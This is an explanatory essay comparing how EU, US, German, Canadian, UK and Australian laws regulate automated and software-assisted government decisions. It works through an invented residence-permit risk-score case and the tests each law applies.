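Several laws restrict automation only when no person takes a real part in the decision. Under these laws, an applicant's legal protection can depend on whether an officer who nearly always agrees with the software is checking it carefully or hardly looking. Other laws base their restrictions on how much the software influences the result, what the government uses it for, or whether the official has any discretion.

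An invented case helps to compare these laws. A woman applies to renew her residence permit. A model trained on past cases scores her risk of breaking the conditions of her stay at 86 out of 100. An officer sees the score and her file, and refuses the renewal. Officers are free to ignore the score, but last year they refused 970 of the 1,000 applicants who scored above 80.

| What the test depends on | Law | Would it cover her case? |
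|---|---|---|
| Who took the last step | Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as written | only if the officer's part was a formality |
| How strongly the score influenced the result | Article 22, as the EU's Court of Justice read it in 2023 | probably |
| Whether the output was a principal basis for the decision | US federal memorandum on high-impact AI | probably |
| What the software is for | EU AI Act | yes, but the main duties start in December 2027 |
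| Whether the official had discretion | section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act | no, because an officer made the decision |
| Whether software contributed at any point | Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | yes |
| Whether a person was meaningfully involved | UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | only if the officer's involvement wasn't meaningful |

### The last step

Article 22 applies only to a decision about an individual that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Refusing a residence permit has legal effects, so her case depends on whether the refusal rested solely on automated processing.

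European data protection authorities agreed in 2018 that an organisation can't escape the rule by having someone approve results without any real influence on them. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning to Uber. It found that the company's decisions to remove some drivers from its app were automated because staff had played little more than a symbolic part in them.

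The applicant would therefore need evidence of what the officer did with her file. A refusal rate of 97% suggests that officers relied on the score, but they might have refused most of those people without it. She can't see how long the officer spent on her case, and the department has little reason to record it.

Article 22 also allows governments to make solely automated decisions when EU or national law authorises them and provides suitable safeguards. A government with a majority can usually pass such a law, but it has to do so openly. According to *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, an article by the law firm Bristows, the EU's Court of Justice treats Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it and so helps applicants who don't know they were scored.

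### Influence on the result

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) established this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA* after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a loan to a person identified as OQ after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. OQ asked how the agency had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the details secret, and argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

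If the Court had accepted this, OQ could not have obtained an explanation from either company. The agency knew how the score worked but said it made no decision, while the lender made the decision but didn't know how the score worked. The Court instead treated the score itself as the automated decision. According to Michalsons, a South African law firm, this applies where a third party "draws strongly" on the score to establish, implement or end a contract. The Court relied on the German court's account that a poor score led a bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", according to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*.

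A 97% refusal rate looks very much like "almost all cases", so the residence permit score would probably count as a decision even though an officer signed the refusal. This is uncertain mainly because the ruling concerned a score that one organisation passed to another under a contract. An immigration office that runs its own model can answer questions about both the score and the refusal, which narrows the gap that worried the Court.

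Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the ruling to a public body two weeks later. The national employment service wanted software to estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work and sort them into three groups, which would get different kinds of help. Advisers could change someone's group. The court held that the estimate could itself be an automated decision if it largely determined the group, and sent the case back to a lower court.

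The influence test is much better than one based on the last step, but "strongly" is hard to measure. Agreement rates can also mislead, as the table shows using two invented scores, each with 1,000 high-scoring applicants.

| | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused when officers see the score | 970 | 600 |
| Refused when officers don't see it | 950 | 300 |
| Refusals that the score adds | 20 | 300 |

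Officers follow Score A almost every time, but it changes few results. They often reject Score B, which changes 15 times as many results. A court that looked only at how often officers agree with a score might restrict Score A and leave Score B alone. A department could measure a score's effect on decisions by hiding it from officers in a random sample of cases and comparing the refusal rates.

US federal agencies use a similar test. In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or other significant effects on matters such as civil rights or access to government services. A system can qualify whether or not a person oversees it. Agencies must test such a system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train the staff who use it, and give people a way to appeal. They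 had a year to comply, and must stop using any system that doesn't meet the requirements unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver.

Agencies decide for themselves whether an output is a principal basis, so an immigration office could say that the principal basis for refusing the woman was the officer's own reading of the file. The memorandum also doesn't cover state governments, so it wouldn't have applied to Michigan's fraud system. It is an instruction to agencies rather than a statute, and it doesn't give people a right to sue, so the woman would have to rely on other law, as the New York detainees did when they challenged the policy of refusing release.

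Enforcement of Article 22 has mostly concerned companies. In 2025 Hamburg's data protection authority fined a finance company €492,000 for not properly explaining its automated refusals of credit card applications. German law generally doesn't let data protection authorities fine public bodies. The Dutch authority did fine the tax service over childcare benefits, but for misusing nationality data, not for automating decisions. Michalsons notes that the Court sent OQ back to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether a German exemption permitted the scoring anyway.

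### The task

Under the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, the rules for a system depend mainly on its purpose. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes helping authorities examine applications for asylum, visas and residence permits, and deciding who gets, keeps or must repay essential public benefits. Developers of high-risk systems must control the quality of their data, keep records and design the system so that people can oversee it. Public bodies that use such a system must assign trained staff to oversee it and, in most cases, assess how it will affect fundamental rights.

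A system on the list can escape these duties if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it doesn't materially influence decisions. The exemption covers four kinds of work:

- a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate applications
- improving work that a person has already finished
- spotting departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing a person's assessment
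- preparing for an assessment, for example by indexing or searching files

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning one that uses personal data to evaluate their traits or predict their behaviour. The residence permit score predicts behaviour, so it would be high-risk even if officers ignored it half the time. This test is far easier to apply than the tests based on influence, because nobody would have to prove how the score affected an officer's thinking.

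The exemption is more worrying at the evidence stage. The Act's explanatory text gives the translation of initial documents as an example of preparatory work. But a mistranslated pronoun or an incomplete summary can destroy an asylum claim, even if the tool that produced it doesn't profile anyone. Translation and summary tools should not get the exemption if they materially influence the outcome, but the developer makes that assessment. It has to document its reasons, but a regulator may not look at them until something has gone wrong.

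The Act also defines AI as a system that infers how to produce its outputs, and its explanatory text excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people. Robodebt's averaging would almost certainly fall outside this definition, as would other if-then systems, however much harm they did.

Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026. An amending law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, so regulators can't yet enforce those duties against a visa office. As adopted, the Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older high-risk systems comply. Its bans have applied since February 2025. One forbids predicting solely from profiling that someone will commit a crime, but it doesn't cover predicting that someone will overstay a visa.

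### The kind of power

Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed authorities to fully automate a decision only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Discretion is a choice about what to do once the facts are settled, such as whether to extend a permit that the law says the office "may" extend. A margin of assessment is an official's freedom to judge whether a vague condition applies, such as whether a candidate is suitable for a post.

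This line fits the moral argument about discretion well. It keeps software out of the case of the family with the bone marrow donor but lets it calculate a fee from a fixed scale. Compliance is also easy to check in advance, because a lawyer can read the statute and see whether it leaves the official a choice.

But section 35a covers only full automation, so it wouldn't apply to the woman's refusal. She would have to rely on the older rule that an official who has discretion must actually use it. If the officer refused her simply because of the 86, a court could set the refusal aside. As with Article 22, she would first have to prove that this was the reason.

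The test also measures discretion rather than stakes. A rule that ends a family's housing benefit on a fixed date may leave no discretion, but the family could lose their home if the database has the wrong date. Section 35a doesn't govern social benefits. A separate German law does, and it allows full automation unless something about the case calls for an official. An authority that automates a decision under that law must consider relevant facts that the person supplies and the automated process would miss. Under a similar rule, the South African applicant could have explained her brother's R700.

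Section 35a would not prevent a legislature that wants more automation from removing the discretion, for example by replacing "may extend the permit" with a list of conditions. Doing so could make decisions more predictable, but it could also leave nobody with the power to help someone whose situation the list doesn't cover.

### Involvement at any point

Canada's directive has the widest scope of these rules. It applies when a system makes or supports an administrative decision at any point in the process, even if an officer makes the final decision. In its scope guide, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat gives examples of what the directive covers and what it doesn't.

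| In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|
| sorting applications by complexity, using criteria that a machine defined | sorting applications by age or province, under rules set in legislation |
| summarising a client's information for an officer who decides eligibility | summarising an unclassified news article for staff |
| a chatbot that recommends a course of action to officers | a chatbot that directs clients to government websites |
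| estimating the probability that a transaction is fraudulent | calculating a cost from published prices and formulas |

The directive covers software that replaces or assists human judgement, whatever technique it uses, so a simple scoring sheet can be in scope while a neural network is not. The guide also counts launching an investigation into someone's conduct as an administrative decision, so the directive covers software that selects people for fraud investigations, even if the investigation finds nothing.

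The residence permit score is clearly in scope. The guide also seems to conflict with the immigration department's view that summaries are outside the decision-making process, because it lists a summary for the officer who decides eligibility as an in-scope example.

A scope this wide makes sense only if the duties vary, since a deportation calls for more precautions than a summary. Canada varies the duties by impact level, so the fact that its rules cover her score wouldn't by itself require an officer to make the decision.

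The exclusion for calculations could exempt a harmful system. Dividing annual earnings by 26 is a calculation, but treating the result as someone's income for a particular fortnight is a bad judgement. The guide supports treating such a system as in scope, because people used their judgement to make the rule. But a department that saw only the arithmetic might never check whether the system was in scope.

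The other gaps depend on who runs the system and when they built it. The directive covers about 97 federal institutions, but not the Canada Revenue Agency, which pays the country's child benefit. National security systems are exempt altogether, though the Secretariat encourages departments to follow the directive for them where they can. Systems from before April 2020 are exempt until a department significantly modifies them, and retraining a model doesn't count as a significant modification if its analytical capabilities stay much the same. Yet retraining can change who gets flagged, as it did each time the Dutch benefits office produced a new scorecard.

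The directive is an internal government rule, and no outside regulator can impose fines under it. Its practical effect comes largely from the impact assessments that departments publish, which lawyers can use in court.

### Britain's move from prohibition to safeguards

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, describes the change in *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of its new guidance. The old law prohibited solely automated decisions with significant effects except under specific conditions. The new law generally allows them if the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them comment on it, contest it and get a person to intervene. Stricter conditions remain for sensitive data such as health or ethnic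 origin. Nationality as such isn't in this category, although it was the most disputed factor in British visa streaming.

A decision is solely automated if no person is meaningfully involved in it. If software alone refused the woman with the score of 86, she could demand that a person look at her case, but if an officer was meaningfully involved, she gets none of these four safeguards, even if the score persuaded him. The law requires organisations to consider how far a decision rests on profiling when they judge whether a person's involvement was meaningful, so she could argue that the officer's was not. Ministers can also define meaningful involvement by regulation, so they could change which decisions count as solely automated without a new Act.

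The ICO found that organisations were unsure what the term requires and that their practice varied widely. Only 1% of British businesses that handle digital personal data reported automated decision-making in 2024. The ICO attributes this partly to many organisations classifying their systems as "decision support" because a person is involved. In a survey of organisations that use AI, 84% said they checked its outputs and 67% said they did so significantly. These answers are self-reported, and the experiments on human review give little reason to take them at face value.

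The guidance matters for public services. By November 2025 the government's register of algorithmic tools listed more than 100 systems, including tools that score benefit claims for risk. The welfare department expects its fraud-detection systems to save £1.6 billion by 2030–31. If the ICO counts an official's quick glance as meaningful involvement, most people affected by these tools will have no right to the new safeguards. A useful test would require evidence from an office's own cases, such as how its officers respond to planted errors.

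### Australia's "evaluative determinations"

Australia has gone further by expressly allowing software to exercise discretion. The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support for people with disabilities and had 774,456 participants in March 2026, according to the Parliamentary Library's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). Parliament passed the bill on 19 August, according to the NDIS Commission's *Parliament passed NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act 2026* (2026). It is now Act No. 66 of 2026, as listed in the Federal Register of Legislation's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act* (2026).

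Australian drafting practice requires express authority from Parliament before a system may make an administrative decision, according to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026). By 2024 Parliament had given such authority in 46 provisions. In a University of Technology Sydney submission, *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) argue that these provisions lack consistent safeguards. They know of no earlier Australian law that explicitly authorised automating discretionary decisions.

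The new law calls these "evaluative determinations". The term covers exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind, such as being satisfied that a requirement has been met. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) describes how automation is meant to work:

1. The head of the NDIS agency authorises a program in writing for a particular provision.
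2. The head publishes an instrument that lists circumstances and the result that must always follow from each.
3. The program checks whether a case fits one of those circumstances, which must be objective enough for software to recognise.
4. If the case fits, the program can make the decision. If it doesn't, the case goes to a person.

For example, a program could approve a cheap piece of equipment that is on an approved list and fits the participant's plan. This is less radical than letting software judge someone's circumstances, because the head of the agency has already turned the discretion into if-then rules. A risk score would be difficult to use here. Software can recognise a score above 80, but the head would have to be satisfied that everyone with such a score must always get the same answer.

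The word "always" is still a problem, because discretion exists for cases that look ordinary but aren't. The new law cuts the time for submitting a claim from two years to 90 days, unless there are exceptional circumstances. A program can detect that a claim arrived on day 95, but not that the participant spent those months in intensive care. The department still gives late claims as an example of what software could reject. The instrument would need to require that late claims submitted with an explanation go to a person.

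UTS (2026) draws the line between decisions with a right answer and those that require someone to weigh factors and choose what is preferable. Brennan and colleagues proposed that software should generally not exercise discretion unless this clearly benefits the person affected. This is essentially Canada's rule that machines may approve but not refuse. Australia's Parliament didn't adopt the proposal. A July amendment added a requirement to publish certain arrangements seven days before they start (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *Changes to NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for future generations) Bill 2026*, 2026). The department's list of later Senate changes contains nothing on automation (*Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)*, 2026).

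The law provides other safeguards. Participants keep whatever review rights they would have had against a human decision, and notices must disclose that a program made the decision. The head of the agency can replace a wrong result but can't delegate this power. The agency processes more than 660,000 claims a day, so if software got one in 1,000 wrong, one person would have more than 660 results to replace every day. Brennan and colleagues wanted ordinary officers to have the power too, which seems plainly right.

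A decision also stays valid if the head fails to take reasonable steps to ensure the program acts lawfully, or if the agency forgets to disclose the program's role. The department argues that doubt about thousands of daily decisions would disrupt people's payments. That is a good reason to protect payments already made, but a weaker one for protecting refusals.

The law currently lets software apply four provisions, mostly about claims and payments. One covers the content of participants' existing plans. The department says it wants this provision so that software can sort supports into groups, but the Parliamentary Library reads the law as allowing software to approve those plans. The minister can add provisions by an instrument that Parliament can disallow, and the department is considering the age and residence requirements for joining the scheme. Those two requirements are good candidates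 for automation. Deciding how much support someone needs would be a much bigger step, and the department acknowledges that it hasn't done the work to justify it.

### The missing Australian framework

Australia's Parliament authorised software to exercise discretion before it had settled the general rules for doing so. The royal commission on Robodebt recommended in 2023 that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) records a public consultation from November 2024 to January 2025. In July 2026 the government put the Attorney-General in charge of work on a framework for federal agencies, as iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported. In early November there was still no date for a draft, according to *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*, a report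 from Australia by the Vietnamese news agency Tin Tức TTXVN.

Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill on 7 September. It would require transparency, human oversight and review rights across federal services, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*. An article on her website, *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026), says the government is unlikely to support the bill because it is developing its own safeguards. The bill was still before the House of Representatives in November.

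In the meantime, the Commonwealth Ombudsman has done much of the enforcement. Brennan and colleagues note that in 2025 he found that the employment department had unlawfully cancelled jobseekers' income support under another automated system. But an ombudsman can only recommend changes, as the dispute over aged care assessments shows.

A narrower duty takes effect on 10 December 2026 under Australia's privacy law, which covers federal agencies as well as larger companies. Carroll & O'Dea's *Is Software Helping Make Decisions About Your Customers Or Staff?* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that the duty extends to programs that only help a person make a significant decision. Organisations that ignore it may face civil penalties, according to Legal 500's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (2026). The woman with the score of 86 would probably be covered, since a score that officers follow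 97% of the time is directly related to the decision. But the department would only have to describe the kinds of decisions it makes with software and the kinds of personal information it uses, in its general privacy policy. It wouldn't have to tell her that she had been scored or what her score was.
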